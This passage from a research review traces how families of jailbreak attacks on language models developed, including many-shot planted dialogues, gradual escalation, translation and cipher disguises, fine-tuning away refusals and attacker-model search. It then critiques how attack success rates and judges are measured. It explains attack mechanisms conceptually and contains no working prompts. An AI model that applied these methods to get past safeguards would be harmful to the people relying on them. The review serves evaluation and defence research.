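This family of attacks has grown quickly since then. Xu and colleagues count attacks that use language models as one of the three dominant types since 2023. AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) belongs to this family despite its name, because it uses language models to devise and refine attacks.

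### Planted examples and long conversations

In 2020, researchers first demonstrated with GPT-3 that language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. In 2023, two teams used this ability against safety training, with prompts containing invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. Rao and colleagues called this "few-shot hacking", and Zeming Wei and colleagues called it an "in-context attack".

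In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues extended the idea from a few examples to hundreds. This was possible because developers had enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023. In the main tests, a handful of examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but a few hundred worked consistently.

This link is one of the firmest in the literature because the later paper acknowledges the earlier work directly. In its first release, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) credited both Rao and colleagues and Wei and colleagues with exploring the short form of the attack. The conference version more exactly credits Rao and colleagues with proposing it and Wei and colleagues with studying it.

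The main new finding was a regular relation between the number of examples and the attack's effect:

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = Cn^(−α) + K.

Here n is the number of examples, and C, α and K are constants fitted to the data. The left side falls as the harmful response becomes more probable, and α determines how fast it falls as n grows. If K is zero and safety training doubles C, an attacker can cancel the effect by using 2^(1/α) times as many examples, or four times as many if α is 0.5. Anil and colleagues found that further safety training, including training on examples of the attack itself, raised C but left α almost unchanged, so the attack needed more examples but could still succeed in a long enough context. In the one model family where they compared sizes, larger models had a higher α and learned faster from the planted examples.

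Performance on unrelated tasks, such as answering quiz questions, followed the same kind of curve as the attack's success, which suggests that the attack uses the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. If so, it would be hard to remove the attack without harming that ability. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), a defence paper from a different team, found that the formula also fit results on at least one small model.

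Anil and colleagues also combined the method with other types of jailbreak. Adding a "competing objectives" instruction raised the chance of a harmful response at every prompt length they tried. Adding GCG strings gave mixed results. A string that helped greatly with no examples helped much less with many, possibly because its effect depended on its position in the prompt. *PANDAS* (2025) explicitly builds on the method, changing what the invented dialogue contains and selecting examples to suit the topic.

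Other methods spread an attack over a real conversation. Crescendo (2024) starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, referring back to the model's replies. Perez and colleagues had already noticed in 2022 that one offensive reply in a dialogue made further ones more likely. Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking both exploit a model's tendency to continue a conversation in the same way, but in many-shot jailbreaking the attacker writes the whole conversation and submits it at once. Neither method is documented as borrowing from the other, and they are better seen as related but separate.

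### Translation and encoding

Some attacks disguise a request by translating or encoding it, and several of these appeared in 2023. Wei and colleagues and Rao and colleagues both tried Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Yong and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and MultiJail also used translation. CipherChat used ciphers. ArtPrompt (2024) disguises words as pictures made of typed characters.

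Attacks that use Base64, ciphers and machine translation look more like parallel discoveries than a family. All three tools were familiar, and anyone who suspected that safety training was mostly in plain English could have thought of trying them. Hong and colleagues put them in one category, which reflects a shared mechanism. Wei and colleagues offered a common explanation, mismatched generalization, in *Jailbroken*. Later authors who cite that paper may have taken their theory from it, but not their method.

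These attacks also behave differently from the forum prompts. In Chu and colleagues' tests, translation into Zulu succeeded 18 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 76 per cent on GPT-4, presumably because Vicuna was too weak to understand the translated prompts.

Researchers combined this family of methods with others almost immediately. In 2023 Wei and colleagues combined an encoding with instructions that put the model's objectives in conflict. ReNeLLM, from the same year, uses a language model to rewrite the request, and Zhou and colleagues class it under both translation and automated search.

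### Changes to the model itself

The sixth line of methods removes refusals from the model itself and leaves the prompt unchanged. It grew out of ordinary fine-tuning, the further training customers use to adapt a model to their own purposes. Peng and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues with showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless. That Qi paper is separate from the one on shallow safety training. Fine-tuning already existed, so only the discovery of this side effect was new.

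Hong and colleagues include several related techniques, such as direct edits to a model's parameters and hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. One of the editing techniques is ROME, which other researchers had developed to change individual facts in a model's memory. The borrowing is clear because the name is the same. Every developer uses fine-tuning in general, so there is little question of who copied it from whom.

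Survey labels can be confusing. Chu and colleagues put MasterKey and AdvPrompter in a "fine-tuning-based" category, but in those methods the attacker fine-tunes a model that writes jailbreaks and leaves the target unchanged. They belong with the line of one model testing another. Generation Exploitation (2023) changes only the settings that control how the model chooses its words, not the prompt or the model's parameters, and does not clearly fit any of the six lines.

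*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a long series of planted harmful examples as shifting the model's responses much as fine-tuning would, although the model's parameters stay the same. If that is right, planting examples and fine-tuning work in similar ways, but this gives no reason to think that the people who developed one method learned from the other.

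### How filters changed the lines

Researchers in 2023 could often test a method against a model with few safeguards around it. In a fully protected system, the same attack has to get past every layer of defense, and a feature that helps against one layer may hurt against another. GCG's gibberish can make a model comply, but it also makes the prompt easy to detect as improbable text. Encoding a request can hide it from an input filter, but if the model replies in plain language, the output classifier can detect the answer.

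When Zou and colleagues tested the first version of GCG, Claude's chat interface blocked many of their attempts, apparently by screening messages before the model received them. In one case they succeeded by combining the automatically generated string with a hand-written step earlier in the conversation. They expected attackers to automate such combinations, because attacks on image classifiers had always eventually defeated the detectors too.

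The clearest measurements come from Chu and colleagues, who tested their 17 attacks under eight defences. Without defences, LAA, a 2024 method that improves a hand-written template by random search, succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average. A single input classifier, PromptGuard, could cut that rate to zero, while PAIR and TAP still succeeded more than 15 per cent of the time with all eight defences in use. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the prompts are. Methods that start from a few human-written prompts produce similar ones, so a filter that has learned the pattern stops nearly all of them, whereas the language model that writes prompts for PAIR and TAP can phrase each attempt differently. The defences date from 2025 or earlier, and the absolute rates are a poor guide to current products, but it is still informative that LAA ranked above PAIR and TAP without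 defences and below them with defences.

This pushes attackers to use natural language and to combine elements. Of the 43 methods in Zhou and colleagues' table, 35 use natural-sounding prompts. The other eight use distorted or nonsensical text, which Zhou and colleagues consider vulnerable to modern safeguards. Thirty-one of the 43 exploit more than one of the four broad types of weakness in their scheme.

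Filters were not the only cause of this. GCG and PAIR are among the 31, and both date from before layered defences were common in testing. Later combinations also had varied motives. Liu and colleagues designed AutoDAN partly to pass filters, but IRIS was designed to transfer better between models, and Anil and colleagues wanted to shorten the prompt. The more direct response to layered defences came later, when FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested combined techniques against several layers and Boundary Point Jailbreaking aimed an automated search at the classifiers themselves.

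Some families of methods have held up better against defences than others. Fixed role-play prompts do badly against filters built to recognise them, and are now used mainly as starting points for new prompts and as a source of ideas. Gradient search remains productive in research on open models, but its typical output is easy to flag. Attacks run by language models borrow heavily from the other families, because an attacking model can use role-play, translation or gradual escalation as the situation requires. Fine-tuning removes a model's own refusals but leaves any separate classifiers in place, so it matters most for open models.

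The table sets out the main links, with strength referring to the evidence that the later method borrowed from the earlier one.

| Later method | Inherited from | What was new | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (2023) | Forum prompts; mutation from AFL | Automatic variation of jailbreaks | Strong: needs existing prompts as seeds |
| AutoDAN, Liu and colleagues (2023) | Forum prompts | Genetic search for readable variants | Strong: needs existing prompts as seeds |
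| AutoPrompt (2020) | HotFlip's use of gradients | Tests a shortlist of replacements | Strong: Zou and colleagues describe the step |
| GCG (2023) | AutoPrompt's search; target from hand-written jailbreaks | Searches all positions, across many requests and several models | Strong: stated by its authors |
| AutoDAN, Zhu and colleagues (2023) | Gradient search, probably through GCG | Readable text | Moderate |
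| PAIR (2023) | Possibly the attacker, target and judge of Perez and colleagues | Revises a refused request after each reply | Weak: other accounts of its origin |
| TAP (2023) | PAIR's refinement by an attacking model | Explores several revisions at once | Moderate: dates and shared design |
| Many-shot jailbreaking (2024) | Few-shot hacking and the in-context attack | Hundreds of examples; a scaling formula | Strong: stated by its authors |
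| *PANDAS* (2025) | Many-shot jailbreaking | Altered dialogues and selected examples | Strong: stated by its authors |
| Crescendo (2024) | No documented ancestor among these methods | Gradual escalation in a real conversation | None for descent from many-shot jailbreaking |
| MultiJail, CipherChat (2023) and ArtPrompt (2024) | A shared weakness in safety training | Different disguises for a request | Weak: parallel discovery is likely |
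| Malicious fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Use of further training to remove refusals | Strong for the procedure; no single originator |

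## What an attack success rate measures

Most claims that one jailbreak works better than another rest on attack success rates, such as the 86.6 per cent that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG on GPT-3.5. They counted a request as a success if any of several strings worked on it. Other papers count differently, and according to *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, researchers have no clear, agreed way of measuring the rate.

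Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two success rates can be meaningfully compared. They start with a clinical trial. Suppose 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 per cent on the standard one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat these figures from the trial as estimates of survival in a wider population. They would reject a trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients it had. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak papers often make similarly mismatched comparisons.

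### The probability behind the rate

A success rate is also an estimate, and what it estimates depends on four choices. Researchers choose a success criterion, which defines the responses that count as harmful, and the population of harmful requests they want to draw conclusions about. They also set the test conditions, including the target model, its settings, and the attacker's access and resources. Finally, they choose a rule for turning several attempts at one request into a single success or failure.

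With one attempt per request, the quantity they want to know is

α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1],

where P is a request drawn at random from the population, R is the target model's response to the attack, and s is the criterion, which equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Nobody can test the whole population or apply the criterion without mistakes. Researchers therefore use a set of n requests and a judge J, and report

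ASR = [J(R₁, P₁) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)] / n.

Statisticians call α the estimand and the reported rate the estimate.

A comparison of two attack success rates can fail because the rates estimate different quantities, or because the requests or the judge are a poor stand-in for what the researchers meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first problem a lack of conceptual coherence and the second a lack of measurement validity. Testing more requests solves neither problem, and measuring accurately doesn't help if the criterion is bad. In their example, a study could measure exactly how often responses contain the word "hibiscus" and learn nothing about safety.

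An attack success rate is normally the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Papers use different rules to determine whether the attacker succeeded on a request.

| Rule | A request counts as a success if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | its only response succeeds | The plain requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison |
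| Any of K responses | at least one of K responses to the same prompt succeeds | Repeated sampling of a plain request |
| Any of several settings | at least one setting of the model produces a success | Generation Exploitation |
| Best single template | it succeeds with the one template that did best overall | GPTFuzzer |

Papers use the names of these rules inconsistently. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" when a request counts as a success if any of the attack's attempts works, while GPTFuzzer uses it for the success rate of the best single template. Suppose an attacker has three templates, each of which works on a different third of the requests. The success rate is 100 per cent if any template may count and 33 per cent for the best template alone. The best template's score will also tend to be slightly too high if the researchers chose it using the same requests, because some of its lead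 will be luck.

### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose each response to a request has the same chance p of succeeding, and that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 0.01, this is 1 per cent for one attempt, about 60 per cent for 90 and about 98 per cent for 392. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the case of 90 attempts to show how far a rate can rise while each attempt stays exactly as weak as before. (This is a different team from the one behind *Beyond Shallow Alignment*.)

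The formula does not suit every attack. An adaptive method uses failed attempts to adjust later ones, which may then have a better chance of success than the first. Later attempts may also have a worse chance, because the provider may notice the failures and block the account. Repeating a request does not help if the model's settings make it give the same answer every time.

Requests also differ in difficulty, so sets of requests with the same average chance of success per attempt can give very different results over repeated attempts. Suppose the average is 1 per cent in three sets. If every request has that chance, 90 attempts at each will succeed on about 60 per cent of them. If a tenth of the requests have a 10 per cent chance and the others have none, the rate can never pass 10 per cent. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the rate stays at 1 per cent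 however many attempts are made. Testing each request once wouldn't distinguish these sets, and putting the average chance into the formula would greatly overstate the result for the second and third. The correct calculation applies the formula to each request separately and then averages the results.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests that have still not produced a success is then roughly

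c × N^(−a),

where c and a depend on the shape of the curve. If a is 0.4, a value they used in a simulation, making ten times as many attempts still leaves about 40 per cent of the resistant requests unbroken. For any single request, by contrast, the chance of repeated failure falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the slower decline of the average to requests with very small chances of success. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the same averaging formally and separates two cases. Some requests may come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, or even the safest may keep some minimum chance of a harmful answer. With such a minimum, the resistant share must eventually fall at least exponentially.

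These differences matter when researchers try to predict the effect of many attempts from a few. Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models, using 159 requests. A simple way to predict the rate after 1,000 attempts is to measure each request's success rate over 100 attempts and put it into the formula. These predictions were too low by 12 percentage points on average, because the formula treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with a 0.2 per cent chance of success per attempt will have no successes in 100 attempts about 82 per cent of the time, but it has an 86 per cent chance of at least one in 1,000. Feng and colleagues' own method, which allows for such requests, missed by 1.7 points on average.

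They also found that one attack did worse than another with a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The ranking of attacks may therefore change with the number of attempts allowed.

### 392 responses against one

In their critique, Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from the 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, the method that changes only the model's settings. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their method and 31 per cent for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

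The 89 per cent figure comes from drawing eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge then decided whether it was a success. The 31 per cent figure for GCG comes from drawing one response to each request, using the final string from a 500-step search. The first figure therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the second estimates how often a single response does. If each response to a request had a 1 per cent chance of success, the request would count as a success about 98 per cent of the time with 392 responses and 1 per cent of the time with one.

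GCG may still be the less effective method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison that would test 392 of the strings GCG produced during its search and count a request as a success if any of them worked. Without such a test, the two published rates can't show which method is more effective.

Huang and colleagues had also claimed that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 100 requests and drew 49 responses to each one under each setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20 per cent except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough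 to produce a success in 49 attempts. Most of the gain therefore came from combining random settings with repetition. This explanation fits the smaller Llama 2 chat model less well, because its single-response rate also rose with randomness.

### The plain request as a baseline

If repetition can raise a success rate this much, anyone proposing a new jailbreak should also show how often repeating the plain request succeeds without it. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks and allowed each about 50 attempts per request, but they tried the plain requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of the same 160 plain requests, and at least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of them. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study, LAA, had reached 88 per cent on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60 per cent.

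A gap of five percentage points on 160 requests is eight requests. But the two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses. Their study also used a setting that makes a model's choice of words unusually random. This can produce incoherent text that a judge may mistake for a harmful answer, and 50 attempts give the judge 50 chances to make that mistake. It is also slightly unclear which model they tested, because the main text names the 7-billion-parameter version and an appendix names the 13-billion-parameter one.

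The result also shows how much the requests differed in their chance of success. Chu and colleagues had reported a rate of 31 per cent for a single plain request on Llama 2 7B. If each attempt at every request had a 31 per cent chance, practically all the requests would have succeeded within 50 attempts, yet 17 per cent still failed.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary level of randomness, using the default setting in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. None of these requests had succeeded in their main experiment, which tried each one once. With 100 attempts, half succeeded at least once when a language model scored the responses using a written guide, and about 42 per cent did in an informal check by hand. If each response has a 0.7 per cent chance of success, a request has about an even chance of succeeding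 at least once in 100 attempts.

This experiment is the better evidence that repetition alone can get harmful answers, because it included a hand check and used the ordinary setting. The model is small and dates from 2023, so neither experiment gives a rate for current commercial systems. But both show that a jailbreak tested with many attempts should be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts.

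### The case for counting any success

Attackers can try again, which is the main argument for counting a request as a success if any of many attempts works. On this view, one refusal is weak evidence that a system is safe. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) treats an interaction as unsafe if any sampled response shows jailbreak-like behavior. In its tests, sampling more responses raised the measured success rate, and much of the increase came in moving from a small to a moderate number of responses.

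This is a good reason to test with many attempts, but it doesn't justify giving one method more attempts than another, since an attacker can also repeat a plain request or reuse a GCG string. The better argument for unequal numbers is that methods need different amounts of computation. GCG's search takes a great deal of it before the attacker gets a single final response, so a comparison at equal computation might reasonably give a less demanding method more responses. The researchers would then have to measure the computation each method uses and hold that equal instead of the number of attempts.

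An attacker also has to recognise success. In a laboratory test the judge does this, but someone who needs a model's help with a dangerous task may not know which of 392 answers is correct. Hundreds of similar requests may attract the provider's attention. A success rate based on many attempts therefore applies to an attacker who can make that many without being detected and can identify the useful answer.

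A tester who only wants to prove that a model's safeguards can fail doesn't need a success rate. One harmful response that a person has checked is enough, however many attempts it took, and the tester can report it to the developer. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism. But a single example can't show how often the failure occurs, or whether a different method would have found it sooner.

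### Requests that are not harmful

Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to cover 16 kinds of use that major providers forbid, ten for each. Even without a jailbreak, the share of requests counted as successes on the first attempt ranged from 31 per cent on Llama 2 7B to 52 per cent on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, it reached 80 to 94 per cent. Either these models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not harmful.

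Chouldechova and colleagues found many of the requests acceptable under any reasonable reading of the providers' rules. One in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

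Many of these prompts were only questions about whether the model could do something. Given a prompt requesting help with posts for a political campaign, for example, Llama 3 replied only by requesting more details. It refused the one request that clearly broke the policy. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80 per cent for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

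Their detailed review covered only one category and relied on their own reading of the policy, so it doesn't establish what share of the 160 requests is harmless. But it casts doubt on other results from the same set. Llama 3 answered 39 per cent of the requests when Chu and colleagues made them plainly, and it may have been right to answer many of those. The resampling baseline of 83 per cent used the same requests, so it has the same weakness.

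Poorly matched requests also undermine comparisons between kinds of harm. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about hate speech are extreme, a model will seem more vulnerable on adult content even if its safeguards are equally good in both areas.

AdvBench, the set of 520 requests that Zou and colleagues used for GCG, contains many near-duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared every pair of requests and found that over 45 per cent of requests had at least one near-identical partner, with a similarity of 0.95 or more. Over 11 per cent were almost exact copies, scoring at least 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 per cent of the requests were unique, against nearly 94 per cent in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data labelling and so has a commercial interest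 in finding fault with free data, but AdvBench is public, so anyone can check for the duplicates.

A model that answers one request will probably answer a near-copy too, so duplicates add little new information and give extra weight to the topics they repeat. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, add that AdvBench includes ambiguous requests, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They also warn that training a model on requests from a public set, or on similar ones, can make it look safer on that set than it is elsewhere.

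### Sampling error with 50 or 100 requests

A different but equally good set of requests would give a somewhat different rate. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 41.7 to 58.3 per cent. Many studies use fewer requests. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159, and say that researchers often explain their choice of requests poorly or not at all.

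Textbooks usually give the interval for an observed rate r as

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this formula for small tests. It assumes that r varies according to a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title) guarantees only for large samples. If an attack fails on all 50 requests, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

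[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 25 successes in 50 requests, the Wilson interval runs from about 37 to 63 per cent, and for 50 in 100 from about 40 to 60. For no successes in 50, it runs from zero to about 7 per cent.

These intervals assume that the requests are independent, but near-duplicates are not. In an extreme case, where every request in a 100-request test had one exact copy that always gave the same result, the test would contain only as much information as 50 requests. The standard error, which determines the width of the interval, would then be √2 times as large as the usual formula gives. Researchers can correct for groups of related requests, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the common correction was also unreliable in small tests. Removing the duplicates first is simpler. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request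 selection from AdvBench that other researchers had already cleared of duplicates.

Researchers who test two methods on the same requests can learn more by comparing the results request by request. Suppose method A succeeds on 30 of 50 requests and method B on 25. If A succeeded on every request that B did, their results differ on only five requests, and A succeeded on all five. If the methods were equally good, a split that one-sided would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. But their results might instead differ on 25 requests, with A succeeding on 15 and B on 10. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 42 per cent of the time. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the rates can't tell how easily chance could explain the difference.

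*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended analysing evaluations as experiments, but Beyer and colleagues found that safety papers still rarely reported their uncertainty. Even a correct confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. It leaves out variation in the model's responses, which can change the result when the same test is run again, and it cannot correct for harmless requests in the test set or a judge that scores responses poorly.

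### What a fair comparison holds equal

To compare two jailbreaks fairly, researchers need to test them with the same requests on the same version of the target model, with the same settings, and judge and count successes in the same way. They also need to allow each method the same number of responses from the model, or set an equal limit on some other stated measure. If one method can adjust its prompts on the test requests, the other should be able to as well.

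A comparison that copies a rival method's success rate from the paper that introduced it rarely meets these conditions. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable setups, which differed in details such as how the software formats a conversation. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent, and it fell to 47 per cent when they left out the system prompt. Many of the gaps between competing methods are no larger than these differences.

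Most comparisons require identical procedures, but identical procedures don't guarantee a fair comparison, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's responses or on the responses to one attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing plain requests both once and with the attack's full budget, and reporting how success grows with the number of attempts. They found that the ranking of two methods reversed when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts, which testing with a single budget can hide.

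Readers can seldom correct a comparison that does not meet these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers often defined the success rate ambiguously and often left its calculation out of the accompanying code. If a paper includes the result of every attempt, anyone can recalculate the rate under a different rule. The records available to Chouldechova and colleagues were not detailed enough to do this, so they ran their own experiments.

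## How a response is judged a success

Human judgment is the usual standard for whether a response counts as a success, but a study can produce thousands of responses, so researchers mostly use a program to classify them. Different programs can classify the same response very differently.

### From refusal phrases to written rubrics

The earliest automatic judges searched a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted a success if they found none. Zou and colleagues used such a list for GCG in 2023. Phrase matching takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it exactly, but a response without a refusal may still be gibberish or fail to address the request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines an earlier claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43 per cent of the time. That figure included every response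 that wasn't an explicit refusal. When Souly and colleagues tried the attack themselves, the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Other researchers used classifiers. Some used existing moderation tools, which detect toxic or forbidden content. But *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a toxic response may not answer the request, and a harmful answer may use neutral language. Others trained classifiers for the purpose. HarmBench (2024), a widely used set of tests for attacks, includes a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to detect whether a response shows a particular harmful behavior. Such a classifier can misjudge kinds of response missing from its training data.

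General-purpose language models are more flexible. A researcher can give one the request, the response and some instructions, and ask for a verdict. The judge in JailbreakBench, another set of tests from 2024, gives a single overall verdict. Souly and colleagues instead had the model answer separate questions from a written rubric, which they called StrongREJECT. The judge first decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It then rates how specific the response is (s) and how convincing it is (c), each from 1 to 5. The score is

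(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8.

Adding the ratings for specificity and convincingness, subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 gives a score from 0 to 1. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, as does a response with the lowest rating for both. The instructions tell the judge to ignore anything irrelevant to the request, to treat a response with no specific help in it as a refusal, and to choose the higher rating when in doubt between two.

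To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses and took the median rating as the reference. The responses came from 17 jailbreak methods and four models, including Dolphin, whose developers had trained it not to refuse. The team added Dolphin because the other three models gave too few harmful answers to test whether a judge could recognise one. All scores run from 0 to 1.

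| Judge | Average over- or underestimate | Average size of error | Agreement with people on the ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The last column is a rank correlation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order as the human ratings and −1 the reverse. Phrase matching tended to put the jailbreak methods in the wrong order. The moderation tool had a smaller average error than the GPT-4 rating, but only because most responses were harmless and it flagged very little. Its average error was 0.76 on responses that people had rated at least partly harmful. Souly and colleagues were testing their own judge, and the HarmBench classifier did almost as well,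 so these results are better evidence against the older judging methods than for any one of the newer ones.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can miss a real success or pass a failure. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of real successes that it recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly passes. If a is the true success rate, real successes make up a share a of the responses and failures make up the remaining 1 − a. The judge will therefore report, on average,

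expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

When an attack rarely works, most of its reported successes can be errors by the judge. Suppose an attack works 2 per cent of the time, and the judge correctly identifies 90 per cent of successes but also counts 5 per cent of failures as successes. The expected attack success rate is then 1.8 + 4.9 = 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are mistakes. This problem especially affects results for well-protected models, because almost all attacks on them fail.

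Even a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can make one look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5, with a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The expected measured ASR is 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other. These numbers determine the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on each system. Because the true ASR is 0.5, accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR exceeds FPR by 0.6. The expected measured ASR is half their sum. TPR and FPR are therefore 0.90 and 0.30 for the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. The judge is more likely to count the first system's responses as successful attacks, whether or not they are, and a reader would take this for a difference in safety.

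If the error rates are known, the equation can be turned round to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For the first system this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5, and for the second (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5. But the error rates have to come from human labels on the same kind of response. Correcting the first system's result with the second system's error rates would give 0.73. The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by TPR − FPR. Here it makes any sampling error in the ASR about 1.7 times as large, and if the judge can barely tell successes from failures, the result is useless.

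In several cases, a judge's errors probably depended on the model or the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that use strings of nonsense may confuse the target into rambling, which some judges count as success. Generation Exploitation had to remove responses consisting only of special markers because its classifier had passed them. Language models used as judges may also favour text they generated themselves.

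A response's style can also affect its rating. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three models rate the general quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, supposedly without changing the information, lowered the average rating by 0.4 points with one model and nearly 2 with another. This suggests that jailbreak judges' verdicts may depend on more than content, but because the models rated quality rather than harmfulness, the experiment doesn't show how often those judges are wrong.

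False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts, for the same reason that real successes do. If a judge wrongly passes 2 per cent of failures and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

An attack that never worked would then have a reported success rate of about 64 per cent. In practice, a judge's mistakes on one request are unlikely to be independent. If a model gives the same plain refusal 50 times, a judge that recognises it once will probably recognise it every time. The risk of a false success is greater when the responses vary, and greater still when an attack uses the judge's scores to guide its search, because the search may find responses that score well but are of no use to anyone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge on the whole procedure, including the selection of the best response,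 and not only on single responses.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues also show how much the choice of judge can change a comparison of attacks. They tested eight methods on three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests from AdvBench, and judged the responses in three ways. The first looked for refusal phrases. The second used the classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper, which was trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third used a larger model, Qwen3-30B, to apply the StrongREJECT rubric, with any score above 0.5 counted as a success.

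The table pools the three models, so each figure is a percentage of 150 cases.

| Method | General idea | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Argues for the request | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| DeepInception | Places the request in layers of fiction | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| AutoDAN (genetic version) | Evolves existing jailbreaks | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| GCG | Searches for a string of tokens | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
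| Rewriting | Rephrases the request repeatedly | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| PAIR | Revises the prompt after each reply | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| In-context attack | Plants examples of compliance | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
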